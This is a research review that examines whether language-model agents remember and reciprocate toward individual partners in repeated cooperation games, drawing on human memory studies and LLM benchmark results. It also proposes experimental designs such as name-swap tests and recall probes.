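To test how such errors would affect cooperation, the researchers simulated a population of 99 players using nine strategies, including tit-for-tat, and let successful strategies spread. When the players forgot at the rates measured with ten or fifteen partners, players who always defected took over in 83% of simulations, and a strategy that stops cooperating forever after a partner defects once took over in the other 17%. Only 6.2% of moves were cooperative, rising to only 12.8% with the lower error rates measured with five partners.

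These results depend on the strategies in the simulation, and people do cooperate in groups of more than five. Stevens and colleagues suggest that people may use tit-for-tat only when they remember the last move, or may judge partners by their general reputation.

### Remembering what kind of partner someone is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* tested whether people remember some kinds of partner better than others. Each participant played ten rounds with each of 20 computer partners. Either 20%, 50% or 80% of these partners always defected, and the rest played tit-for-tat. About ten minutes later, and again after about a week, participants tried to pick out their partners from a mixture of old and new faces and classify them as cooperators or defectors.

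The analysis covers 99 people, after the researchers excluded 27 who almost never cooperated and so had little chance to discover who played tit-for-tat. The 99 people included recognised the old faces with 99% accuracy in the first test and 98% a week later. The researchers report that about nine in ten participants in both of the unequal groups remembered the rare type better, whether it was defectors or cooperators.

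However, the way the researchers corrected for guessing almost guarantees this result. For each type of partner, they took the percentage that a person classified correctly and subtracted the percentage of all partners to whom that person gave the same label. Suppose 4 of 20 partners are defectors, and someone remembers all 20 correctly. Their corrected score is 100 − 20 = 80 for defectors but 100 − 80 = 20 for cooperators, so they seem to remember defectors far better despite making no mistakes.

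The same happens with imperfect memory. Let a_D and a_C be the shares of defectors and cooperators that a person classifies correctly, and let s be the share of defectors in the group. If the person recognises every old face and no new ones, the corrected scores are

defectors: (1 − s)(a_D + a_C − 1)

cooperators: s(a_D + a_C − 1)

With 20% defectors, anyone who does better than chance scores four times as high for defectors as for cooperators. With equal numbers of defectors and cooperators, the two scores are always identical, and 84% of participants in that condition had equal scores.

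The researchers found the same pattern with other scoring methods. They also cite an analysis of other experiments that separated memory from guessing and found an advantage for the rare type. The effect may therefore be real, but the corrected scores are not good evidence for it. The near-perfect recognition after a week is a more secure finding. It shows that people can remember whom they have met for much longer than the memory-decay model might suggest, although recognising a face is easier than recalling that person's last move.

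An agent that remembers only a partner's type, such as "Ash is usually cooperative", may show no name-swap effect in an interleaved test unless some partners behave consistently. The same is true of an agent playing tit-for-two-tats. If rare types are easier to remember, an agent might also appear better at tracking defectors because the script contains few of them. Using equal numbers of cooperators and defectors avoids this problem.

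### A memory task between rounds

Doing a demanding task between rounds can change the rule that people follow. In *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Milinski and Wedekind (1998) had students play the repeated game either without interruption or with a turn of the card-matching game Memory after each round.

When students played the prisoner's dilemma without interruption, most used strategies related to win-stay, lose-shift, which depend on both players' last moves. The rest used generous tit-for-tat, which depends only on the partner's last move. When students also played the game Memory between rounds, more of them used generous tit-for-tat. Those who kept to the more complex strategies did worse at Memory but better in the prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that the two tasks drew on the same limited mental resources.

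The filler was unrelated to the game, so the experiment cannot separate reciprocity from echoing. It does show that filler can change how forgiving someone is. When an experimenter compares a short lag with a long one, the person may therefore be using a different strategy at each, even if they remember the partner's move equally well.

Later studies of an extra task had conflicting results. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations* (Mieth, Bell and Buchner, 2016) reports no effect on cooperation. But in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), people cooperated less while they classified a continuous series of tones.

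The kind of extra task people were given may explain part of the disagreement. In *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015), people used strategies less well when the extra task required them to keep updating the information they held in mind, but not when they only had to remember it. An interleaved test requires constant updating, because each meeting replaces one partner's last move while the others stay the same.

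### More cooperation without more generosity

The human results suggest that experimenters could easily mistake an AI agent's weaker use of its partners' records for greater generosity in larger groups. Suppose an agent cooperates in 66% of rounds when it has two partners and in 73% when it has eight. Weaker use of the records can produce exactly this rise, as the following figures from the memory-decay formula show.

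| Situation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two partners | 92% | 39% | 66% |
| Eight partners, weaker use of the record | 78% | 68% | 73% |
| Eight partners, greater generosity | 95% | 52% | 73% |

The last two rows have the same overall rate but differ in the other columns. When the agent makes less use of the record, it cooperates less with cooperators and more with defectors. When it becomes more generous, it cooperates more with both. An experimenter who reports only overall cooperation cannot tell these cases apart.

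The memory-decay model also allows a more exact check. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In this model, the average log-odds in the two middle columns equals b, the agent's default tendency, which is 1.0 in the first two rows and 1.5 in the last. If an agent fits the model, this average stays the same when only its use of the record changes. The mix-ups in the crosstalk model would behave differently, because they replace one partner's record with another's instead of making the agent fall back on its default.

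Supplying the missing information is another way to find the cause. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* found that people's cooperation rate fell to about 10% when they had no record at all. With a language model, the experimenter can repeat the record just before the choice. If the agent's cooperation with eight partners then returns to 66%, it was probably having trouble finding or using the earlier moves. If the rate stays at 73% and the agent still cooperates more with both kinds of partner, greater generosity is the better explanation.

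The experimenter should list every partner's last move in random order, because repeating only the current partner's last move would make it the latest move in the context again.

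## Do language-model agents treat their partners as individuals?

No published experiment seems to have put a language-model agent through the full design, with several scripted partners in one context and other partners' moves filling the lag. This appears to be true of both older models and those released in the second half of 2026, although a test of the newest models would be easy to miss.

Several experiments vary who the partner is. The one closest to the full design measures how often agents check each teammate's work, and some models singled out a teammate that had given wrong answers. The evidence from cooperation games is much weaker.

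### Fixed and changing partners

The simplest test compares an agent that keeps the same partner with one whose partner changes every round. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, five small open models played 100 rounds under each arrangement. The paper's human data come from an earlier experiment with more than 90 people in each arrangement.

People cooperated about half as often when partners changed, while Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated. Gemma 7B's cooperation rate fell from 93% to 88%, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when partners changed, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

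These models may only seem indifferent to who their partner is, because the two arrangements differed in several ways. With a fixed partner, the agent was told that it was playing "the SAME other player" and was shown all earlier rounds, most recent first. With changing partners, it was told that the opponent would change and was given no history for any particular opponent. It is unclear from the paper whether the agent still saw an unlabelled list of its earlier rounds. Either way, it had no information that would let it treat one opponent differently from another.

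The partner also behaved differently. In the fixed arrangement both agents had a memory, while in the changing one the partner had none. The reported points make it possible to work out how often the partner cooperated. The game paid 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 to a lone defector, whose partner got 0. Over 100 rounds, an agent's total is therefore

points = 100 + 3 × (partner's cooperative moves) − (agent's own cooperative moves)

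| Model | Partner | Agent's cooperative moves | Agent's points | Partner's cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | fixed | 28 | 177 | 35 |
| Phi | changing | 50 | 248 | 66 |
| Gemma | fixed | 93 | 289 | 94 |
| Gemma | changing | 88 | 270 | 86 |
| Qwen | fixed | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Qwen | changing | 100 | 300 | 100 |

Phi's partner cooperated almost twice as often in the changing arrangement. If Phi saw the earlier rounds, it may simply have responded to more cooperative moves. Qwen's partner never defected, so we can't tell from these games what Qwen would do after a defection. Two tit-for-tat players would also have cooperated in all 200 rounds.

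The last column contains only whole numbers, which is consistent with a single game per model and arrangement. Even if the rounds were independent, the standard error of Gemma's five-point drop would be about four points. Phi's change is much larger, but we can't tell from one game per arrangement how much its cooperation varies from game to game.

Direct reciprocity can produce more cooperation with changing partners than with a fixed one, so that result isn't evidence against it. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, so an agent playing it cooperates every time if it never meets the same partner twice, but retaliates when a fixed partner defects. People cooperate less with changing partners because defecting is safer when the partner will have no chance to respond. Both results can occur without anyone remembering which partner did what.

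### Neighbours on a network

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison with much larger groups, using Llama 4, the model whose overall cooperation was closest to people's. The table shows how often people and agents cooperated on a regular grid and on an uneven network where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

| Network | People, fixed neighbours | People, changing neighbours | Llama 4, fixed neighbours | Llama 4, changing neighbours |
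|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Uneven | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

People cooperated about eight points less with changing neighbours than with fixed ones on both networks. Llama 4 cooperated five points less on the grid but five points more on the uneven network. On the fixed grid, Llama 4 agents that had just defected also responded to the share of cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction to people.

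Each agent made one choice for all its neighbours. It also saw only the previous round, so the experiment did not test whether it would reciprocate after a delay.

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let agents make decisions about individual neighbours. Eight agents played 16 rounds of a game in which each either paid to benefit all its neighbours or paid nothing. Between rounds, an agent could drop a randomly selected neighbour or connect to a randomly selected stranger. The models were small open versions of Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3.

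An agent that dropped defectors and kept cooperators would be treating its neighbours as individuals. But the prompt included an instruction to decide "based on a neighbor's previous action", so such an agent might only be following instructions. The published results also don't break these decisions down by what the neighbour had done. Groups of cooperative models gained connections, while groups of Gemma 3 agents, which cooperated less, lost them. This could be because agents dropped defectors, or because the models that cooperated most readily were also the most willing to connect with anyone.

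### New co-players with a visible record

*CoopEval* provides a comparison with stronger models. Its researchers tested four ways of sustaining cooperation in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma:

- *Repetition*: agents play the same co-player again and again.
- *Reputation*: agents get a random new co-player every round and see how that co-player behaved in earlier rounds.
- *Mediation*: agents can let a third party choose for them under rules that everyone knows in advance.
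- *Contracts*: agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

Reputation had two versions. In the simpler one, an agent saw what its new co-player had done in recent rounds. In the fuller one, it also saw what that co-player's earlier partners had done in their own games. Repetition and both versions of reputation used records of the last three rounds.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. They converted average payoffs to a scale on which 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. Without any of the four mechanisms, the average was 0.07. It rose to 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediation and 0.80 with contracts, but only to 0.32 and 0.23 with the two versions of reputation.

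| Model | Same co-player | New co-players, simple record | New co-players, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

All the models did worse when co-players changed. Scores fell most for Gemini 3 Flash, which had one of the highest reciprocity indices that Affonso measured against a single partner. The averages are imprecise (0.59 ± 0.14 for repetition and 0.32 ± 0.14 for the simpler form of reputation), partly because they combine four quite different games, but the direction is the same for every model.

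The models clearly used the records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against co-players who had defected in the previous round. Oddly, they also cooperated less with co-players who had just cooperated than with those who had no record yet. This comparison is hard to interpret because only first-round co-players lack a record, and by the second round an agent may have met a defector itself. If it has that information, it could be responding to that earlier defection instead of to its new co-player's record.

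In CoopEval, as in an interleaved test, agents meet several co-players and choose separately each time. However, a new co-player's record shows how it treated others. Cooperating on that basis is *indirect reciprocity*, helping someone because they helped other people, and doesn't depend on who previously helped the agent. The prompt supplies the relevant record just before each choice, so an agent can copy the last move in it without remembering anyone. The experimenters also did not script the co-players' moves to create conflict trials.

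The fall in cooperation could be strategic too. An agent that defects against a repeated co-player can expect that player to retaliate, whereas with new co-players, punishment depends on strangers reading its record and acting on it. Another model classified the agents' written reasoning and labeled 58% of the reasoning under reputation as showing uncertainty about the other players. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition, mostly in reasoning from Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini, and not at all under reputation.

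### Checking one teammate more than the others

The experiment closest to an interleaved test, reported in *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), measured whether an agent pays to check a teammate's work. An agent that trusts a teammate can save the money, but it risks acting on a wrong answer.

Four agents, A, B, C and D, have to escape from a room by giving a four-part password. A, B and C run on the model being tested, and D follows a script. The game works as follows:

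1. Each agent gets one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself.
2. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a complete password.
3. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

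An agent can only infer that D gave a wrong answer, either from two agents endorsing different answers to D's puzzle or from a volunteer dying. The agents carry a summary of what has happened from one game to the next.

Some models check far more than others, whatever their teammates do. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If the model with memory made fewer checks, Chen counted the difference as trust.

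When D was always right, four models made far fewer checks than at baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.3 to 2.2, GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2.6 to 0.6. GPT-5.4 Mini cut its checks less, from 1.9 to 1.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. These counts cover the whole team, so they show that agents relaxed after a run of successful games, but not whether they treated D as an individual. Testing that requires knowing whom they checked after D made a mistake.

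Chen reports that when D had failed once, in the first game, the share of checks aimed at D rose from 7% at baseline to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It stayed at about 24% for both Claude models. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini focused on the culprit, while the Claude models rechecked the whole team.

The picture changes if we compare the same models with and without D's failure, instead of using the no-history baseline. Multiplying the total number of checks by D's share gives these approximate numbers per game:

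| Model | Checks of D: no failures | Checks of D: one failure | Checks of the others: no failures | Checks of the others: one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 1.65 |

GPT-5.1 singled out D. Gemini made 0.76 more checks of D, but also 1.37 more of its two other teammates combined, or about 0.69 more of each. Opus increased both kinds of checks, and Sonnet's behaviour hardly differed. These figures come from only five runs without failures and ten with one failure, so small differences may be due to chance.

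The Claude models did single out D after two failures close together. The table shows the same calculation for three schedules:

| Games in which D failed | Opus: checks of D | Opus: checks of the others | Sonnet: checks of D | Sonnet: checks of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.69 | 1.82 | 1.11 | 1.76 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 0.50 | 1.61 |

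After D failed in games 1 and 2, both models checked D much more than they did when D was always right, and checked the others less, so general caution cannot explain the change. How recently D failed cannot explain it either, because failures in games 1 and 5 led to fewer checks of D than failures in games 1 and 2, even though the second failure came later. The averages for the later schedule include three games before the second failure, which may account for some of the difference for Opus but not for Sonnet. Chen suggests that an agent is more likely to write "D is unreliable" in its summary after two failures in a row.

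Some of these responses also lasted. In games 9 to 11, GPT-5.1 still aimed 82% of its checks at D if D had failed in games 1 and 2, and 92% if D had failed in games 4 and 5. D had given only correct answers since those failures, and the other teammates had been active throughout. An agent that responded only to D's latest answer, or to the latest event in the team, would have stopped singling out D by game 9.

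This is the best available evidence that language-model agents can treat a partner as an individual after a delay. An important flaw is that D always had the fourth puzzle, so an agent that learned "the fourth answer is often wrong" would behave exactly like one that learned "D is often wrong". Giving D a different puzzle in each game would distinguish these two possibilities. Adding a second scripted teammate with its own randomised failures would bring the experiment close to a full interleaved test.

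Even then, the experiment would measure judgements of reliability rather than reciprocity, because checking a careless teammate is sensible even for an agent with no interest in returning favours or punishing anyone. The agents also had a reminder of D's record in their summaries, so the delay tested what they wrote down as well as what they could find in a long transcript.

### Keeping track of a single opponent

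Other experiments test whether an agent can form and update beliefs about one opponent. An agent that cannot do this will probably struggle with four opponents, but one that can may still confuse several opponents with each other.

Some of these experiments give the agent different kinds of opponent in separate games. De Melo and colleagues found that models cooperated more with a generous counterpart than with an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating while earning more itself. Jung and colleagues use the same contrast to measure whether agents adapt to their partners. An agent that only echoed its partner's moves would show the same difference, because a generous partner cooperates more often.

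Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, changed the opponent's strategy mid-game. In their results table, the best-performing model took 3.7 rounds to recover after the change, and ten human participants took 5.4. They write in the abstract that the models rival or surpass people, but in the introduction that the models adapt worse.

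Faster adaptation would not show that the models had learned more about their opponent. An agent that only copies its opponent's last move adapts to a new strategy after one round, while an agent that has learned a lot about its opponent may take longer because it has more to revise.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* provides more direct evidence of such a picture. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of 30 rounds against five kinds of opponent. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they measured which type of opponent it considered most likely and whether it was going to defect.

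The model's belief about its opponent tended to change before its intended move did. Against an opponent that always defected, the belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning in a typical round. Against tit-for-tat, it settled 88% of the way through. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong belief, the model had held the correct one earlier in the same reasoning. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, and then defected itself.

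Once the model had inferred that its opponent would cooperate unconditionally, it usually defected to earn more. In one game, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. This agent is tracking its partner, but a test that counts only returned favours would score it as ungrateful or confused. In an interleaved test, it might defect against a partner because that partner had always cooperated. Scripts in which every partner sometimes defects make this less likely.

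A zero effect can also arise when an agent fails to work out what a record implies, even though it could use the conclusion if given it. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this in a game of hide-and-seek. The opponent was an algorithm that kept an explicit estimate of what the focal player would do next, so the researchers had access to its exact prediction. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of 54 cases when they gave it this estimate, up from 36 without it.

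GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to infer the estimate from past moves, with errors about twice as large as those from always giving the same middling answer. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before predicting the opponent's next move did not clearly improve its predictions. The game was competitive and had one opponent, so the result may not carry over to favours. Still, it suggests that an agent could treat Ash and Elm differently if the prompt summarised what each was like, even if it failed to distinguish them in a long transcript.

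### A fixed tendency, echoing or the prompt?

When an agent behaves the same way with every partner, the simplest explanation is a fixed tendency to cooperate or defect, and such tendencies seem to be common. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model either cooperated far more than the 20% to 50% typical in human experiments or did not cooperate at all.

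A rate close to 0% or 100% leaves little room for partners to make a difference, but it doesn't show that the tendency is fixed. An agent that plays against a copy of itself may never see the behaviour that would make it change, as happened with Qwen. Scripted partners solve this problem because they defect regardless of how the agent plays.

Echoing is harder to rule out. It could explain why Phi cooperated more when its partner did, and why the models in CoopEval defected against co-players whose records ended in defection. It fits Chen's results less well, since GPT-5.1 kept singling out D after several games without a failure. Studies of history length such as *The Memory Curse* (2026) cannot test it because the opponents stay the same throughout.

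Agents may also continue behaviour they formed with one partner after that partner is replaced. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that this can happen, and that the behaviour ends when researchers wipe the agents' memory.

The wording of the prompt may affect cooperation more than a change of partner does. Fardnia and colleagues found that agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 89% when the prompt asked them to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when it asked them to maximise society's wealth. Both increases are larger than any effect of changing partners in the small open models, including Phi's rise of 22 points.

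The prompt in the fixed-partner experiment may have weakened the models' responses to their partners. Its instructions were to act as a human with a limited ability to work out the best strategy, to treat the history as "for reference only, not a rule to follow", and to choose based on an "overall impression". A model that follows these instructions has reason to respond to the general tally and ignore its partner's last move.

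Telling an agent that its partners will change tests how it reacts to that statement as well as whether it uses their records. The name-swap test avoids this problem because both prompts contain the same instructions.

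## Can a language model retrieve which partner did what?

An agent that treats Ash and Elm alike may not be inclined to return favours, or it may not remember who did them. A *recall probe*, a direct question such as "What did Ash do the last time you played?", helps to distinguish these cases.

### Asking in a separate copy

If the experimenter asks just before the choice and the agent answers "Ash cooperated", that answer becomes the latest move in the context. An agent that only copies the latest move will then cooperate with Ash, so the question will have caused the behaviour it was meant to explain. Asking after the choice is no better, because the agent may fit its answer to what it has just done.

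With a language model, the experimenter can make two copies of the transcript. One ends with a request for a move against Ash and the other with the question about Ash's last move, so neither answer can influence the other. The experimenter can't do this with a person, who would remember the question.

In an early example, *Nicer Than Humans* asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 about the rules, the scores and past moves at every round of three 100-round games, including which action a player had chosen in a given round. Accuracy on most types of question was between 80% and 100%. But there was only one opponent, and the questions about past moves gave the round number. In an interleaved test, the probe should give only the partner's name, because the agent has to find the right round itself when it chooses a move.

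The scripts should contain equal numbers of cooperative moves and defections, or an agent that always answers "cooperated" could score well. Guessing still gives 50% accuracy. If an agent either retrieves the correct answer or guesses at even odds, an accuracy of a means it retrieves the answer on a fraction 2a − 1 of the trials, so an agent with 80% accuracy retrieves 60% of the answers.

### Four combinations of recall and choice

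A choice is *partner-matched* if it is the same as the current partner's last move. The table shows which conclusion each combination of answer and choice supports.

| Recall of Ash's last move | Choice against Ash | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Right | matched | direct reciprocity, if it is more common than a fixed tendency would make it |
| Right | unmatched | the agent could find the record but followed something else, such as Yew's latest move or a more forgiving rule |
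| Wrong | unmatched | a memory failure in an agent that does reciprocate, because the choice fits the move it wrongly reported |
| Wrong | matched | chance, a fixed tendency, or a choice based on information missing from the answer |

The pattern across trials is more informative than any single trial, which is inconclusive because an echoing agent with a poor memory also produces wrong answers and unmatched choices. The next table shows three invented agents that each answer 80% of the probes correctly on conflict trials, where Ash's last move differs from the latest move by anyone else. Ash's last move was to cooperate in half of these trials.

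| Agent | Right, matched | Right, unmatched | Wrong, unmatched | Wrong, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns whatever move it recalls | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Echoes | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The top row assumes that the agent makes errors on the same transcripts in both copies. If errors instead occur independently in each copy, the same reciprocator produces 64%, 16%, 4% and 16%. On 16% of trials, it would then seem to know Ash's move and ignore it, when it had only failed to find the move in one of the two copies. Running each copy several times shows how much the answers and choices vary from run to run.

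### Knowing the answer without using it

A model may answer questions about the record correctly and still not use it when choosing an action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* provides evidence that this happens. Three open models played repeated two-action games against opponents that chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate the opponent's strategy from each model's internal activity just before the model chose. They then calculated what each model would have earned by playing the best reply to that estimate.

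The best reply would have earned more than the model's play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B's estimate was good enough to achieve 96.2% of the possible improvement. The models also underused the estimates they gave when asked directly. However, they had to answer with a single letter, and a model that can write out its reasoning first may make better use of the information it has.

A wrong answer to a recall probe is also ambiguous, because the information may still be present in the model's internal activity. In four of the study's five comparisons, the classifier was more accurate than the model's own answers.

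A correct answer therefore shows that the agent can find Ash's record when a question directs it there, but not that it looks for the record when deciding how to treat Ash. To test that, the experimenter needs another copy that supplies the record, which is the purpose of the ledger described below.

### How a model links a name to a move

Researchers call the link between a name and whatever goes with it *binding*. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models use such links to answer questions like "What does Tim love?" They describe three mechanisms:

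- The *positional* mechanism finds the place of the right pair in the list, such as fourth, and takes the answer from there.
- The *lexical* mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word "Tim".
- The *reflexive* mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

The reflexive mechanism exists because these models read from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the model has not yet reached "pie" when it processes "Ann", so it cannot store anything about pie with her name. To answer "Who loves pie?", it needs a pointer to "Ann" that it stored with "pie".

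All three normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers used pairs of texts to separate them:

- Text 1: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Text 2: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They ran a model on both texts and copied its internal state at the end of text 2 into the run on text 1, just before it retrieved the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer to text 1:

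| Mechanism | What the copied state refers to | Answer after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair containing Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |

The model might have answered "pie" because the copied state already contained the answer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in text 2 with "cod", which does not appear in text 1. If the copied state had contained the answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it did not. The model did answer "cod" when they copied the state one processing step later, after retrieval.

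Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups of linked words, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and the end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. In the two models they tested at every length from 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism became weaker in the middle as the list grew, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms partly made up for this.

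The researchers measured these percentages after setting the mechanisms against each other, so they aren't error rates in normal use. In one test, accuracy was 98% before they interfered with the model.

### A list of partners

Suppose the context contains the list "Ash cooperated, Elm defected, Oak cooperated, Yew defected". With only four partners, all three mechanisms should work well. With 20, an agent asked about a partner in the middle of the list might give a neighbour's move instead. This error depends on where the entries are, not on which is most recent, so γ wasn't designed to measure it. The experimenter can detect it by moving each partner through every position.

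The wording of the probe also affects which mechanism the model uses. "What did Oak do?" gives a name and requires a word that comes after it, so the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism when position is unreliable. "Who defected?" gives the move and requires the name, so the model relies more on the reflexive mechanism. The probe should give the name and require the move, because the agent also sees a partner's name when it chooses.

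When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of unrelated filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened in the model they tested, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Long filler in a delayed test could therefore make a partner's record harder to find, even if it contains no other partner's moves.

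Each name appeared only once in these experiments. In a repeated game, Ash's name appears with every move Ash has made, and the agent has to find the latest move.

### When older moves intrude

Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when older memories get in the way of newer ones, as when someone gives their old phone number after changing it. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for it with a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat". Updates to different categories were mixed at random, and the model had to give the latest value for each category.

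As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Most errors were earlier values from the right category, though at the highest update counts models also gave values that had never appeared.

More updates also make the text longer, which could explain the decline. Wang and Sun therefore kept the stream the same length and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two categories to below 5% with 46. Text length is therefore not the only limit, but this test measures the effect of tracking more items rather than of having more old values for each.

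Telling the models to forget earlier updates hardly helped, and their errors then clustered around the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange helped more. In it, a user asked for the current values and an assistant gave them, as if that task were finished. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

Repeated moves by one partner have the same structure. Ash is the category, each of Ash's moves is an update, and a tit-for-tat player needs only the latest one. There are usually far fewer updates, though. Ash has moved twice in the eight-round schedule used earlier, and would move 25 times in a 100-round game with four partners.

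### Old moves by the same partner, or moves by someone else?

A model can err by retrieving an old move by the right partner or a recent move by the wrong one. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that mistakes about time were far more common than mistakes about identity. They used a similar stream of 46 categories and asked for a category's first or latest value. Of the 9,753 errors about the latest value, 56.1% were older values from the right category and 0.7% were values from another category. In most of the other errors, the model gave no value.

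The categories make this comparison too favourable. A model can reject "hammer" without remembering where it appeared, because a hammer is not a kind of visual art. The word "defected" gives no such clue about whether it belongs to Ash or Yew.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of whether models keep similar records apart. The model had to report a record's current value, an arbitrary identifier, after seeing up to 256 old ones. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one in 32 of 36 cases. When the researchers assigned those old values to a different record, it answered all 36 correctly, so neither the identifiers nor the amount of text explains the errors.

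In that comparison, the misleading values came before the correct one, whereas on a conflict trial another partner's move comes after the correct one. Guo and colleagues tested a similar situation in dialogues about meal, music and learning preferences. They updated a second preference just before asking about the first. Qwen2.5-7B then gave an old value of the right preference in 16.0% of cases and a value of the wrong preference in 16.5%. A more recent update to something else can therefore cause mistakes about which item a value belongs to, at least in this small model.

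When the dialogue mentioned an old value again near the question, old-value errors rose to between 75.5% and 94.5%. Some of these mentions could have been read as a renewed preference, and labelling them as historical reduced the rate to 25.5%. An experimenter should still avoid stray references to old moves just before a choice.

### What an old-move error looks like in the tests

In the schedule with four partners, Ash defected and then cooperated, while Elm cooperated and then defected. If an agent that plays tit-for-tat retrieves a partner's older move with probability e, then

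name-swap effect = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

An agent that makes this mistake a quarter of the time has an effect of 0.5 instead of 1. If it made the mistake more than half the time, the effect would be negative, and the agent would seem to punish its helpers. Its estimated γ would remain 0, because it never uses another partner's record.

Interference can also look like forgiveness. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model that copies each value with a probability equal to the attention it receives, where attention is the weight the model gives to each part of the text. Suppose the latest move gets A times as much attention as each of k older moves by the same partner. Then

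P(copy the latest move) = A / (A + k)

If A is 10, the agent copies the latest move 91% of the time when there is one older move, 71% with four and 29% with 24. Suppose Ash cooperates 24 times and then defects. The agent copies one of the cooperative moves 71% of the time, so it usually cooperates, as a forgiving agent would. If it attended equally to every move, its chance of cooperating would equal Ash's overall cooperation rate. A recall probe can help distinguish the two agents, because a forgiving agent would report that Ash had just defected, while the copying agent would usually answer that Ash had cooperated.

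With only two possible moves, a wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake came from. "Defected" could be Ash's older move or Yew's latest. The experimenter can solve this by using gifts of different sizes instead. If Ash gave 2 coins and later 7, and Yew has just given 9, answering 2 suggests the model retrieved Ash's older gift, and answering 9 suggests it retrieved Yew's.

### Results for newer models

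The strongest models that Guo and colleagues tested can now track simple updates. After 256 old values, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave the current one in all 36 cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 34, with all three reasoning before they answered. Models differed more on Chattaraj and Raj's harder task, which had up to 300 values in each category. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for retrieving first values and 170 for latest ones, while OpenAI's older o1 scored 186 and 22.

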